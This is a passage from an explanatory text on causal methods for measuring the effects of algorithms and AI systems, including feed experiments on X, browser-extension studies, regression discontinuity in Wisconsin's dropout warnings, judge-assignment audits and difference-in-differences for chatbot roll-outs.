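and the sum, 0.141, is about 2.9 standard errors from zero. Chance alone would rarely produce an asymmetry this large. The evidence is weaker for single questions. On the Trump investigations, the corresponding sum is 4.5 points with a standard error of about 2.7, which is compatible with equal and opposite effects.

The asymmetry could still have arisen because the people in the two groups differed. Randomisation makes the comparison within each group fair, but participants had chosen which group they started in. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older, more often white and more likely to have a college education (63% against 56%), and they used X more.

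Gauthier and colleagues tested this explanation by reweighting each group to resemble the other. To match on college education alone, for example, each graduate in the chronological group would count as 0.56/0.63 = 0.89 of a person and each non-graduate as 0.44/0.37 = 1.19. The results held up after reweighting. The researchers also used recorded characteristics to predict who would have chosen the chronological feed. If those characteristics explained the asymmetry, the effects should have varied with the prediction, but they did not vary significantly.

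Reweighting can't correct for traits nobody recorded. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that people who value autonomy or control may both choose the chronological feed and react differently to the same posts. In a stronger test, researchers would switch the algorithm on for a random group of chronological users, then switch it off again for a random half of them. If that half kept their new opinions, that would be direct evidence of persistence, and researchers wouldn't need to compare two self-selected groups.

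Even the first group may not show how the algorithm affects people who are new to it, because the algorithmic feed was the default and many people who chose the chronological feed had probably used the algorithmic one before. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the sociologist Celia Díaz Catalán points out that the study covers only people who already used X frequently, so it provides no information about newcomers.

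### Changing the feed inside the browser

A browser extension is a small program that can edit a web page after the site has sent it. Researchers can use one to move or hide posts without the platform's help, which lets them test changes that the platform's settings don't offer.

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi and colleagues, 2025) used this method on X during the 2024 US presidential campaign. For ten days, an extension re-ranked the feeds of 1,256 participants. A language model identified posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party, and the extension moved them up for some people and down for others. Participants who saw less of this content felt warmer towards the other party and those who saw more felt colder, with changes of more than 2 points on a 100-point scale. The effect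 appeared within days, as Beckwith notes in *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X’s feed can alter political attitudes*.

Gauthier and colleagues found no effect of X's own algorithm on affective polarisation, which is compatible with the result from Piccardi and colleagues. Piccardi and colleagues intervened directly on exposure to hostile posts, a mediator in the causal graph, so their result supports the arrow from hostile posts to attitudes. How much X's ranking affects attitudes through these posts also depends on how much it changes people's exposure to them.

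Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, hid posts instead of moving them. They used a browser extension to observe 742 people on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for two weeks, then to hide toxic posts and comments from a random 391 of them for the next six weeks. A classifier scored each text by the share of human readers likely to find it rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and the extension hid anything that scored above 0.3. It typically did so within half a second and left no gap on the page.

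The extension hid about 7% of posts, comments and replies, which reduced the average toxicity of what people saw by 73%. A combined measure of engagement fell by 0.054 standard deviations. People spent 1.3 fewer minutes a day (9%) on Facebook. But they spent 1.8 more minutes a day (22%) across 38 related websites where the extension hid nothing, with most of the increase on other social media such as Reddit.

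If Facebook had run the experiment, it would probably have measured the drop in time spent on its own site but not the increase on other sites. It might have concluded that hiding toxic posts makes people use social media less, when they may have just moved to other sites. People whose feeds the extension filtered also posted less toxic material, by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter relative to the average, although the extension never hid their own posts.

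The platforms did not know what the extension had hidden, so their recommenders kept sending equally toxic posts to the treated and control groups. This makes the experiment cleaner. If a platform adopted the same rule for everyone, however, its recommender and the people who write posts might adapt, so the long-run effect could differ.

Hiding toxic content can itself have unintended effects. *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar six-week experiment with 664 people on Facebook, X and Reddit. In the group whose toxic content was hidden, symptoms of anxiety and depression, measured with standard questionnaires, rose by 0.15 standard deviations (interval about 0.05 to 0.25). The share of people with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. Loneliness also rose, and the researchers suggest that even hostile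 posts can contain news about friends and political allies.

In an extra control group, the extension hid a similar share of posts at random. Without this group, any effect might have come from having a thinner or less well-ranked feed. Random hiding did not detectably affect mental health, and the harm from hiding toxic posts remained in a comparison with this group (0.20 standard deviations). The researchers preregistered the experiment, but the result is surprising enough to need replication before anyone bases a moderation policy on it.

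Researchers can also use an extension to test their own rankings. Northwestern University (2026) describes a study that compared a chronological feed with two others, one imitating the engagement-based ranking of major platforms and one designed to reduce the influence of extreme users. Researchers know exactly how the imitation works, but its effects may differ from those of a platform's real model.

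### Two rankings for the same person

For some outcomes, researchers can observe both potential outcomes for the same user. A user's browser can load the algorithmic feed and the chronological feed at almost the same moment, so researchers can measure the difference in content without comparing different people.

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli and colleagues audited Twitter's feed algorithm without the company's help, using 806 users in February 2023. They collected the first ten tweets from each user's algorithmic and chronological feeds, showed them to the user in random order and asked about each one. Among political tweets, 62% of those the algorithm chose expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed. Hostility towards the tweeter's political opponents appeared in 46% of the algorithm's political tweets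 and 38% of the chronological ones. Users said the algorithm's political tweets made them feel worse about the other side, by 0.17 standard deviations.

Users slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall (by 0.06 standard deviations) but liked its political tweets less than the chronological ones (by 0.18). The researchers then simulated a ranking based on which tweets users said they wanted to see. It contained less anger and hostility, mainly because it removed tweets from the other political side, but hostility towards the other side did not fall. A ranking that satisfies people's stated preferences could therefore reinforce an echo chamber as a side effect.

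Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026) describes a more recent audit that used the same kind of comparison. Researchers surveyed 715 X users about their personal values and scored the posts in both of each user's feeds against those values. The algorithmic feed was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with a user's values than posts that matched them.

Neither audit can measure how the feeds affect people over time. Milli and colleagues recorded reactions to individual tweets, and irritation at a tweet may fade within hours. The algorithm can also affect the chronological feed. If writers have learned that angry posts spread further, both feeds will contain more anger than they would on a platform that had never ranked by engagement, so comparing them understates the algorithm's total effect.

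### Automated accounts

A person's viewing history reflects both what a platform recommended and what the person wanted to watch. Researchers can separate the two by using automated accounts, or bots, whose clicks they control.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to YouTube in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. Several bots first watched the same videos from a real user's history, so that YouTube would treat them alike. One bot then kept watching what the user had watched, while the "counterfactual" bots followed fixed rules, such as clicking on one of the recommended videos. The difference between the first bot and the counterfactual bots estimates how the user's own choices departed from what the recommender alone would have supplied.

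If, for example, highly partisan videos made up 60% of the real user's later history but only 45% of what the rule-following bot watched, then following the recommendations would have reduced partisan viewing by 15 percentage points. Hosseinmardi and colleagues found that relying only on recommendations did lead to less partisan viewing on average, especially for people who watched a lot of partisan material. In another test, bots with a partisan history switched to moderate videos. The recommendations beside the video lost their partisan slant after about 30 videos, while those on the homepage adapted more slowly.

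These results count against the claim that YouTube's recommender was pushing typical users towards extremes at the time. But the method attributes a user's existing tastes to the user, even if earlier recommendations shaped them. If last year's recommendations created Ana's interest in partisan videos, a bot that copies her viewing history will make that interest look like her own choice. The X experiment suggests that this matters, since X's algorithm changed whom people chose to follow.

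Bots also have no beliefs, moods or sleep habits, so researchers can use them to measure only what a recommender supplies. Few people behave like a bot that always clicks on the top recommendation, and a platform might treat suspected bots differently from real users. But bots are cheap and expose nobody to harm. They are well suited, for example, to testing what a platform would recommend to a 13-year-old who lingers over videos about dieting, which would be unethical to test on a real child.

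### Assigning people to use a chatbot

Chatbots are easier for outsiders to study because anyone can give volunteers an account and instructions. However, researchers at MIT ran the best-known long trial with the operator, OpenAI. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025) reports that 981 people used ChatGPT daily for four weeks and sent more than 300,000 messages.

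The researchers randomly assigned each participant a form of chatbot (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and a type of conversation (personal topics, non-personal topics or anything the participant liked). This produced nine groups of about 109 people each. At the end, the researchers measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. Personal conversations slightly increased loneliness compared with open-ended ones, though they tended to reduce dependence.

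People who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more. The researchers did not randomise time spent, so loneliness may have led to heavy use instead of the reverse. Adjusting for loneliness at the start of the study would help, but a break-up in the second week could still increase both loneliness and use.

The same problem affects another result, though less obviously. The voice versions seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but this advantage shrank among heavy users. The experiment randomly assigned the form of the chatbot but not how much people used it, and the form may have influenced who became a heavy user. If contented people will talk to an engaging voice for an hour but only lonely people will type for that long, the heavy users of the two versions are different kinds of people.

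The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can compare ways of using ChatGPT but can't show whether using it is better or worse than not using it. To estimate the effect of heavy use, researchers could randomly set different daily limits or randomly remind some participants to use the chatbot more. As with the assigned feed on X, they could then divide the reminders' effect on loneliness by their effect on minutes of use. If the reminders affected loneliness only through use, the result would estimate the effect of an extra minute among people who respond to reminders.

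### Who takes part, and who refuses

People who volunteer for these studies differ from users in general. In the Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues, 56% of participants were Democrats, compared with 41% of Twitter users in a national survey. This doesn't bias the comparison between feeds for those who took part, but it can make their average effect differ from the average among all users. If an algorithm shifted the opinions of 8% of non-Democrats and no Democrats, the average effect would be 0.44 × 8 = 3.5 points in this sample and 0.59 × 8 = 4.7 points among users nationally. Weighting can correct for party, but perhaps not for willingness to install a researcher's software.

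Extension studies also depend on people who use social media on a computer. In the first toxicity experiment, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues advertised to desktop users, who reported doing about 60% of their Twitter use and 56% of their Facebook use on a computer. The extension could not hide anything on their phones, so the experiment measured the effects of a partial reduction in toxicity. The advertisements and instructions never mentioned toxic content, to avoid attracting people with strong views about it. During the six-week intervention, 10.6% of participants dropped out, with no significant difference between the groups.

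A harder problem arises when people refuse to go without the model. In 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published an experiment in which 16 experienced software developers worked on 246 real tasks. METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI, and tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. When METR repeated the experiment with newer tools, some developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) reported that between 30% and 50% of those who did take part had kept some tasks out of the study for the same reason.

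Developers are most likely to withhold the tasks on which AI helps them most. Suppose all tasks take equally long without AI, and AI saves 40% of the time on half of them and nothing on the rest, for an average saving of 20%. If developers withhold half of the tasks on which AI helps, the measured saving will be only about 13%. Randomising the remaining tasks can't correct this, because the withheld tasks were never in the experiment. METR concluded that its new estimates were unreliable and probably too low, and began changing the experiment's design.

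When people refuse to do certain tasks without AI, overlap fails because researchers have no chance of observing those people doing those tasks without it. Higher pay might persuade some of them. Researchers can also compare two versions of a model, but this doesn't measure the effect of using the model instead of nothing. Recruiting a comparison group that works without the model gets harder the longer it has been in use, which is a reason to start such studies early.

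### Researchers' data access under EU law

Many of these studies must rely on what participants report or what a browser can record. For example, Gauthier and colleagues could not check most people's feed settings, though X presumably could have. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal way to get some of the missing data. It applies to online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated as very large. It covers a chatbot only if the chatbot falls under such a designation.

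The article gives researchers two kinds of access to data. Those who meet certain conditions, including independence from commercial interests, can study data that are already public on a platform. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million for breaches of the Act that included obstructing this access. To study private data, researchers must belong to a research organisation, and a national regulator must approve them and their project. The detailed rules for access to private data took effect on 29 October 2025. A company can ask the regulator to amend a request if it does not have the data, or if providing them would endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets.

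The private data can include the content individual users saw, their engagement histories and the results of a company's own A/B tests. With these, researchers could measure compliance directly, check whether people who dropped out differed from those who stayed, and look for side effects in the company's past experiments. The research must concern systemic risks in the EU, such as risks to elections, minors or mental health, or measures to reduce them, so a study of purely American effects would not qualify. Article 40 lets researchers request the records of an experiment, but it does not let them require a company to run one or decide which users get a model.

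## Natural experiments inside the decision rule: cut-offs and chance assignment

Even if a company or public agency never runs an experiment on its model, its ordinary procedures may assign people to different treatment almost at random. Many systems use a cut-off score to decide what action to take, so people just above and just below it are treated differently despite having nearly identical scores. Others send each case to whichever judge or caseworker is on duty. Anyone with the records can use this near-random assignment to measure the system's effects, including effects the operator never looked for.

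### Comparing people on either side of a cut-off

In a hypothetical example from Wheeler's *Regression Discontinuity Designs*, a model predicts each patient's chance of being diagnosed with diabetes within two years, and patients who score above 30% get a caseworker who tries to prevent it. Comparing everyone who has a caseworker with everyone who doesn't would make caseworkers look harmful, because the patients who get them were already more likely to fall ill. But patients who score 30.1% are hardly different from those who score 29.9%, except that they have caseworkers. A regression discontinuity design compares patients just above and just below the cut-off and attributes any jump in the outcome there to the caseworker.

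With S for the score and c for the cut-off, the effect is the difference between two limits:

effect at the cut-off = lim(s → c from above) E[Y | S = s] − lim(s → c from below) E[Y | S = s]

This equals E[Y(1) − Y(0) | S = c] if the average of each potential outcome changes smoothly with the score near c. The design needs this smoothness because every patient above 30% has a caseworker, so overlap fails.

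Few patients score within a hair of the cut-off, so the analyst usually fits a line to the outcomes on each side and extends both lines to the cut-off. Suppose there are 1,000 patients in each of these bands:

| Predicted risk | Caseworker | Developed diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| 26–28% | No | 27% |
| 28–30% | No | 29% |
| 30–32% | Yes | 25% |
| 32–34% | Yes | 27% |

At the cut-off, the line from below reaches 30% and the line from above reaches 24%, so caseworkers reduce diabetes by an estimated 6 percentage points. Comparing only the two middle bands gives a reduction of 4 points, which is too small because the patients with caseworkers were at slightly higher risk to begin with. The standard error of the 6-point estimate is about 3.1 points, so the 95% interval just includes zero, even with 4,000 patients.

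The same calculation works for unintended outcomes. If 18% of patients just below the cut-off report severe anxiety and 23% of those just above it do, being flagged and getting a caseworker has raised the rate of severe anxiety by 5 percentage points.

The analyst must also choose the bandwidth, which is how far from the cut-off to include people. A wider bandwidth includes more people, but a straight line may fit their outcomes badly. Halving the bandwidth cuts the error from fitting a straight line to a curve to about a quarter, but it halves the number of people, which makes the standard error about 1.4 times as large. Careful analysts therefore report the estimate at several bandwidths.

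The comparison fails if people can manipulate their scores. A nurse worried about a patient at 29% might re-enter a blood pressure reading to push the score to 31%. Patients just above the cut-off would then include the ones who worried nurses most. A histogram of scores can reveal this by showing too few patients just below 30% and too many just above. The analyst also checks that characteristics fixed before the score, such as age and earlier illnesses, do not jump at the cut-off. Neither check detects a second policy with the same cut-off, such as an insurer's offer of free gym membership to anyone above 30%, so the analyst has to ask what else the score triggers.

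### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Wisconsin's education department launched its Dropout Early Warning System in 2012. The system uses more than 40 characteristics to predict whether pupils in grades 5 to 8 will finish high school on time, and labels each pupil's risk as low, moderate or high. Counsellors use the labels to decide which new high-school students to help first. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) studies the system's effects using records of about 215,000 eighth-graders.

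About 97% of students with a low-risk label graduated on time, compared with 83% of those with a moderate-risk label and under 70% of those with a high-risk label. These rates show that the system ranks students sensibly, but they don't show whether the labels help or harm them.

The software puts a margin of error, nearly always about 0.03, on either side of each student's predicted probability of graduating. It assigns the high-risk label if the whole range is below a cut-off of 0.785, the low-risk label if the whole range is above it, and the moderate label otherwise. The label therefore changes at predicted probabilities of roughly 0.755 and 0.815, which creates two natural experiments. Perdomo and colleagues used only districts that logged on to the system at least once a year and chose a bandwidth of 0.01 for their main estimates.

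| Change of label | Bandwidth | Students | Effect on on-time graduation, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high | 0.005 | 952 | +5.7 (−4.0 to 15.5) |
| Moderate to high | 0.01 | 1,888 | +4.8 (−2.0 to 11.6) |
| Moderate to high | 0.02 | 3,461 | +2.4 (−2.5 to 7.3) |
| Low to moderate | 0.01 | 2,746 | +2.2 (−2.7 to 7.1) |

Perdomo and colleagues found no bunching of scores at the cut-offs, and students on either side had similar attendance, demographics and schools. They conclude that the high-risk label may have raised graduation by about 5 points, but that they can't rule out no effect. The estimate halves when the bandwidth doubles, so the 5-point figure deserves little weight, although they describe the result as robust to the bandwidth and the intervals overlap heavily.

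The estimates are imprecise because only 1,888 students, less than 1% of the total, were close enough to the upper-risk cut-off to be included. Fitting a sloping line on each side of the cut-off also nearly doubles the standard error compared with a randomised experiment on the same students, so the design was about as informative as a randomised experiment on 500.

The study measured only graduation, which the model was built to predict and the department hoped the labels would increase. It therefore doesn't show whether the labels had unintended effects, such as changes in teachers' expectations or students' confidence. Route Fifty's *Takeaways from our investigation into Wisconsin’s racially inequitable dropout algorithm* (2023) quotes Kennise Perry, a former Milwaukee student who thought her schools had probably seen her as high risk. She said that labelling children this way meant not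 giving them a chance.

The graduation estimate combines any such discouragement with the benefit of extra help. The main interval extends only to −2 points, so a large net harm to graduation near the cut-off is unlikely. But tutoring could have offset real discouragement, and some students could have graduated less confident than they would otherwise have been. Researchers could test for this by surveying students on both sides of the cut-off.

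The scores may also have affected who got help first. Among groups of students whose actual graduation rate was 80%, White students scored around 0.35 and non-White students around 0.6. Counsellors who worked upwards from the lowest score would therefore have reached White students before non-White students at equal risk. Perdomo and colleagues could not determine whether this widened the gap in graduation rates.

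### When the cut-off only changes the odds

A discontinuity can reveal unequal effects that do not appear in the written rule. In New York City, pupils who pass a statewide exam are almost certain to move up a grade, while schools hold back about 13% of those who fail. In *Retention Heterogeneity in New York City Schools*, Almond, Lee and Schwartz (2016) compared pupils near the pass mark. Failing increased the chance of repeating the year 25% more for girls than for boys, and 120% more for Black pupils than for White pupils. If failing raised a White pupil's chance by 8 percentage points, it would raise a Black pupil's by nearly 18. The pass mark was the same for everyone, so the difference arose from what happened after the exam. A model's flag could have similarly unequal effects if staff can choose how to respond to it.

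Statisticians call this a fuzzy discontinuity because failing changes the chance of repeating the year but does not determine it. To estimate the effect of repeating, the analyst divides the change in graduation at the cut-off by the change in the share who repeat, as for compliers in the experiment on X. If failing makes pupils 10 percentage points more likely to repeat and 1 point less likely to graduate, repeating lowers graduation by 1/0.10 = 10 points among pupils held back because they failed.

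Exam failure serves here as an instrument, something that changes who gets the treatment and affects the outcome only through that treatment. It is doubtful that labels meet the second condition. If a "high risk" label discourages students even when nobody tutors them, dividing the jump in outcomes by the increase in tutoring would wrongly attribute the discouragement to the tutoring. The undivided jump is still a valid estimate of the label's total effect at the cut-off.

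### Decision rules with many inputs

Some systems combine several criteria instead of applying one cut-off to one score. A lender might require a minimum income, a maximum debt and a favourable output from a neural network. Narita and Yata (2021), in *Algorithm is Experiment*, show how to find the natural experiment in such a rule. An algorithm that uses only recorded inputs can't respond to anything else about a person, whereas a loan officer might also react to an applicant's manner. The algorithm's recommendation is therefore unrelated to potential outcomes among people with the same inputs.

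The difficulty is that a deterministic algorithm gives everyone with the same inputs the same recommendation, which leaves nobody to compare them with. Narita and Yata therefore look at slightly different inputs. Let A(x) be the probability that the algorithm recommends treatment for someone with inputs x. The quasi-propensity score, which they call the approximate propensity score in this version of the paper, is the average probability of a recommendation in a shrinking neighbourhood of x:

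q(x) = lim(δ → 0) of the average of A(x*) over all x* within distance δ of x

q(x) is 1 if the algorithm would treat everyone near x and 0 if it would treat no one. On a smooth boundary between treated and untreated regions, it is ½. At a corner where an applicant only just meets two separate requirements, it is ¼, because a quarter of the surrounding points meet both. Where the algorithm assigns treatment by lottery, q(x) is normally the lottery's probability of treatment. Narita and Yata prove that, if average outcomes vary smoothly near the boundaries, the data identify the recommendation's effect at x when q(x) is strictly between 0 and 1. Almost every algorithm has such points.

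The analyst approximates the score by running the algorithm on many slightly altered copies of each person's inputs. If it recommends a loan for 300 of 1,000 altered copies of Ana's application, her score is about 0.3. The analyst discards people with scores of 0 or 1, then compares those who got a recommendation with those who did not, adjusting for the score. The recommendation can serve as an instrument for the treatment if people don't always follow it.

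Narita and Yata applied this method to US hospital funding during the Covid-19 pandemic. The government set aside $175 billion for health-care providers and used a rule based on hospital characteristics to decide which hospitals were eligible. Eligibility increased a hospital's funding by about $14 million on average. An ordinary regression suggested that each extra $1 million enabled a hospital to take 5.58 more Covid patients, or about 78 more for $14 million. Controlling for the quasi-propensity score instead gave estimates of 1.03 to 4.08 fewer patients per $1 million. Narita and Yata conclude that the money had little or no effect on the number of patients, even several months later. The ordinary regression was probably biased because the policy was meant to help hospitals hit hard by the pandemic, which would have had more Covid patients even without the money.

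The method works for trained models as well as for rules like the funding rule, provided the analyst can run the exact version that made the decisions. Operators should therefore store old versions of their models, along with the inputs for each decision. Outsiders can't calculate the score unless they can run the vendor's model.

### Chance assignment to human reviewers

When a model that is not itself random passes cases to people, the person who receives each case may still be chosen at random. Suppose a model flags benefit claims as possible fraud, and an office assigns each flagged claim to whichever caseworker is free. Strict caseworkers suspend payments on 60% of flagged claims and lenient ones on 40%. Six months later, 22% of claimants assigned to strict caseworkers are behind on rent, compared with 18% of those assigned to lenient ones. The estimated effect of a suspension is (22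 − 18)/(60 − 40) = 0.20, a 20-percentage-point increase in the chance of being behind on rent.

This estimates the effect of suspending a flagged claim, among claims that a strict caseworker would suspend and a lenient one would not. It assumes that strict caseworkers would suspend every claim that lenient ones would. It also assumes that caseworkers affect rent only through suspensions, which would be false if strict caseworkers also took longer to pay valid claims. To find out whether the flag itself changes decisions, the office would have to randomise whether caseworkers see it, as in trials of risk scores shown to judges.

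### Outcomes recorded for only some cases

Random assignment to reviewers can also help when a decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. A judge deciding on bail wants to know whether a defendant would miss court or commit a new offence if released, but nobody can observe this if the judge detains the defendant. This is the selective labels problem, and it affects both a model trained on released defendants and an audit of that model.

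If a biased manager demands more of Black applicants than of White ones, the Black applicants who get hired tend to be stronger in ways the data don't record. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) shows that, as a result, the more biased the manager was, the more an algorithm trained on the hired workers will favour Black applicants. An auditor therefore can't assume that a model reproduces the bias of the people who generated its training data.

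If courts assign judges at random, differences between judges can help fill in the missing outcomes. Suppose three judges see comparable defendants:

| | Released | Misconduct among those released |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 70% | 24% |
| Judge B | 80% | 27% |
| Judge C | 90% | 30% |

The misconduct rate among released defendants rises by 3 points for every 10-point increase in the release rate. Extending the line to a judge who releases everyone gives 33%, an estimate of the rate among all defendants. This assumes the line stays straight, but Judge C's records bound the true rate. Judge C releases 90% of defendants, and 30% of those released commit misconduct, so the rate among all defendants is at least 0.9 × 30% = 27%. It is at most 37%, which would require everyone Judge C detained to commit misconduct if released.

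*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2021) applied this approach to 595,186 New York City cases heard by 268 judges between 2008 and 2013. The researchers trained a model to predict misconduct, defined as missing court or being arrested for a new crime, and had it recommend release for the same share of defendants as the judges released (73%). The city had not used this model, so the study measures what its recommendations would have been, not their effects on defendants.

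They defined discrimination as a difference in recommended release rates between White and Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. For defendants of race r who would commit misconduct if released, the share recommended for release is

E[T × Y* | race r] / E[Y* | race r]

where T is 1 if the model recommends release and Y* is 1 if the defendant would commit misconduct. Neither average is directly observable, so they extrapolated both across judges. Their estimates imply a share of 0.226/0.346 = 65% for White defendants and 0.213/0.436 = 49% for Black defendants. Averaged over defendants with and without the potential for misconduct, the gap was 7.9 points, although the model did not use race as an input.

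An audit of released defendants alone would have put the gap 1.2 points lower, so selection caused little bias in this case. That result may not hold in hiring, where an employer might observe the performance of only one applicant in twenty and the extrapolation would have to go much further. In *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (2024), the same researchers report also using judge assignment to build algorithms that removed this kind of discrimination and predicted more accurately.

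### The flag's effect and the system's effect

A cut-off can be used to estimate a flag's effect only on people whose scores are close to the cut-off. In Wisconsin, the comparison is between students labeled high risk and students labeled moderate risk, all with roughly a 75% predicted chance of graduating. The effect could be quite different for a student with a 30% chance. An operator could learn about more people by replacing the cut-off with random assignment across a wider range of scores.

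A more serious problem is that the whole system can affect students on both sides of the cut-off. If counsellors trust the scores and stop making their own checks, students just above and just below it both lose those checks, so the loss produces no jump at the cut-off.

The jump can also be large when the system does not improve outcomes overall. Suppose a school has 100 students on each side of the cut-off and can tutor 100 of these 200 students. Tutoring raises a student's chance of graduating from 75% to 85%. Without the system, the school tutors 50 students from each group, and 160 of the 200 graduate. With the system, it tutors only the flagged students, and 85 flagged and 75 unflagged students graduate. The flag appears to raise the graduation rate by 10 percentage points, but the total is still 160 because the system only moved 50 tutoring places from unflagged to flagged students.

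Perdomo and colleagues also looked for effects away from the cut-offs. If the scores had changed outcomes, the system's scores and labels could help predict graduation even in a model that already included the students' other characteristics. Adding them to such a model made no measurable difference to its accuracy. But this is weak evidence that the system had no effect, because the test works only if scores vary among students with the same characteristics, and only yearly retraining produced such variation.

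To judge the system as a whole, the analyst has to specify what would replace it. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, use the term "bureaucratic counterfactual" for what an organisation would do without a predictive model, such as giving priority to certain categories of people. In Wisconsin, Perdomo and colleagues considered a simpler rule that used only information about schools and districts. Of the 11% of students this rule ranked as most at risk, 68% graduated, compared with 61% of those picked using individual data as well. Perdomo and colleagues argue that an intervention that raised the graduation rate of the selected students by 5 points would raise the state's rate equally under either rule. This assumes that the intervention would work equally well for both groups. The school-based rule would also miss struggling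 students in successful schools.

Money spent on improving predictions could also be used to screen more people. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, analysed a mathematical model and records of German jobseekers. They found that screening more people usually identified more of the worst-off than improving the predictions did, except when the predictions explained almost none or almost all of the variation in outcomes.

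Estimating the effect of having a warning system requires some schools or districts to go without one. Perdomo and colleagues describe a trial that the US Department of Education ran in 2014, with 73 schools and about 38,000 students in three Midwestern states. About half of the schools were randomly assigned to adopt an early-warning system. After a year, those schools had slightly less chronic absence, but no detectable difference in suspensions or in the share of students with low grades.

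## Natural experiments in time: roll-outs, updates, bans and outages

A new model rarely reaches everyone on the same day. A company may launch it in one region before another, a regulator may ban it in one country, or an outage may make it unavailable for an afternoon. An analyst can compare how outcomes change with and without the model to estimate the effect of the whole system, which can't be estimated from a cut-off inside it.

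### Subtracting the change that would have happened anyway

Suppose a phone company introduces a customer-service chatbot in the north of a country but not yet in the south. The company counts complaints per 1,000 customers:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| North (chatbot introduced) | 50 | 65 | +15 |
| South (no chatbot) | 40 | 48 | +8 |
| Gap between them | 10 | 17 | +7 |

The north's rise of 15 overstates the chatbot's effect if something else, such as a price increase, led to more complaints everywhere. The gap of 17 afterwards is misleading too, because northerners already complained more. Difference-in-differences subtracts the south's change from the north's:

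(65 − 50) − (48 − 40) = 7

The estimate is that the chatbot caused 7 extra complaints per 1,000 customers. It relies on the parallel-trends assumption, which is that without the chatbot the average outcome would have changed by the same amount in both regions:

E[Y_after(0) − Y_before(0) | north] = E[Y_after(0) − Y_before(0) | south]

The south's records give the right-hand side, but nobody can observe the left-hand side because the north had the chatbot in the second period. The assumption allows permanent differences between the regions, such as an older population in the north, but it requires that nothing except the chatbot change complaints more in one region than in the other. A storm that brought down phone lines only in the north would violate it.

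The parallel-trends assumption also depends on whether changes are measured in absolute or percentage terms. Complaints in the south rose by 8, which is 20%. If complaints in the north would also have risen by 20% without the chatbot, they would have reached 60, and the chatbot's effect is 5 instead of 7. Trends can't be parallel on both scales when the regions start from different levels and complaints are changing, so the analyst should choose the scale and defend the choice before seeing the result.

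With 10,000 customers sampled in each region and period, the 95% interval for the estimate is 7 ± 8.6, which does not account for regional events such as a storm. With 20 regions on each side, the analyst could estimate how much complaints vary between regions for other reasons and include that variation in the interval.

### Testing whether the trends were parallel

An event-study plot shows the gap between the groups in each period, minus the gap in the last period before the launch. If the trends were parallel, the points before the launch lie close to zero. Suppose the gap between north and south was 1, 4, 7 and 10 in the four quarters before the chatbot arrived, and 17 in the quarter after. The gap was already growing by 3 a quarter, so it would probably have reached 13 without the chatbot, which gives an estimated effect of 4.

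A flat plot is reassuring, but a small sample can hide a slope, and the plot can't show the effect of a storm that hit just as the chatbot launched. As with unrecorded confounders, the analyst can calculate how large a violation would erase the result. People may also react before the launch. If call-centre staff start leaving when the company announces the chatbot, complaints may rise early, making the last period before the launch a poor baseline.

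Placebo tests look for an effect where there should be none. With a placebo date, the analyst repeats the calculation as if the chatbot had arrived a year earlier. An estimate of 6 for that year would suggest that complaints often rise faster in the north than in the south at that time of year. A placebo outcome is one that the model can't affect but a rival explanation would. If the chatbot answers only billing questions, it shouldn't affect complaints about broken lines. If those complaints also rose by 5 more in the north than in the south, a storm or some other regional problem is a likely cause of much of the 7.

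### When regions adopt at different times

Companies often release a model in waves. To estimate its effect from a staggered roll-out, analysts have commonly used a two-way fixed effects regression:

Y_it = a_i + b_t + τ × D_it + error

Here a_i is a constant for each region, b_t is a constant for each period, and D_it is 1 once region i has the model. With two regions and two periods, τ is the 7 calculated above. But with staggered adoption, the regression also uses regions that already have the model as comparisons for later adopters. If the model's effect is still growing in the early regions, the regression treats that growth as a background trend.

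Suppose the chatbot adds 5 complaints in its first period and 15 in its second, and nothing else changes:

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early region | 50 | 55 (chatbot) | 65 (chatbot) |
| Late region | 40 | 40 | 45 (chatbot) |

The chatbot's three effects are 5, 15 and 5, an average of 8.3, but the regression's estimate is exactly zero. Between periods 1 and 2, complaints rise by 5 more in the early region, which has just got the chatbot, than in the late region. Between periods 2 and 3, they rise by 5 in the late region as it gets the chatbot but by 10 in the early region, which already has it, so the chatbot seems to prevent 5 complaints. The regression averages these two differences, +5 and −5, which gives the largest effect, 15, a weight of −½.

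*When can we get away with using the two-way fixed effects regression?* (2025) explains that negative weights can stop the regression from recovering any meaningful average. But the regression is simple and its estimates vary little from sample to sample, so the paper develops tests for whether effects differ enough between groups of adopters to cause bias.

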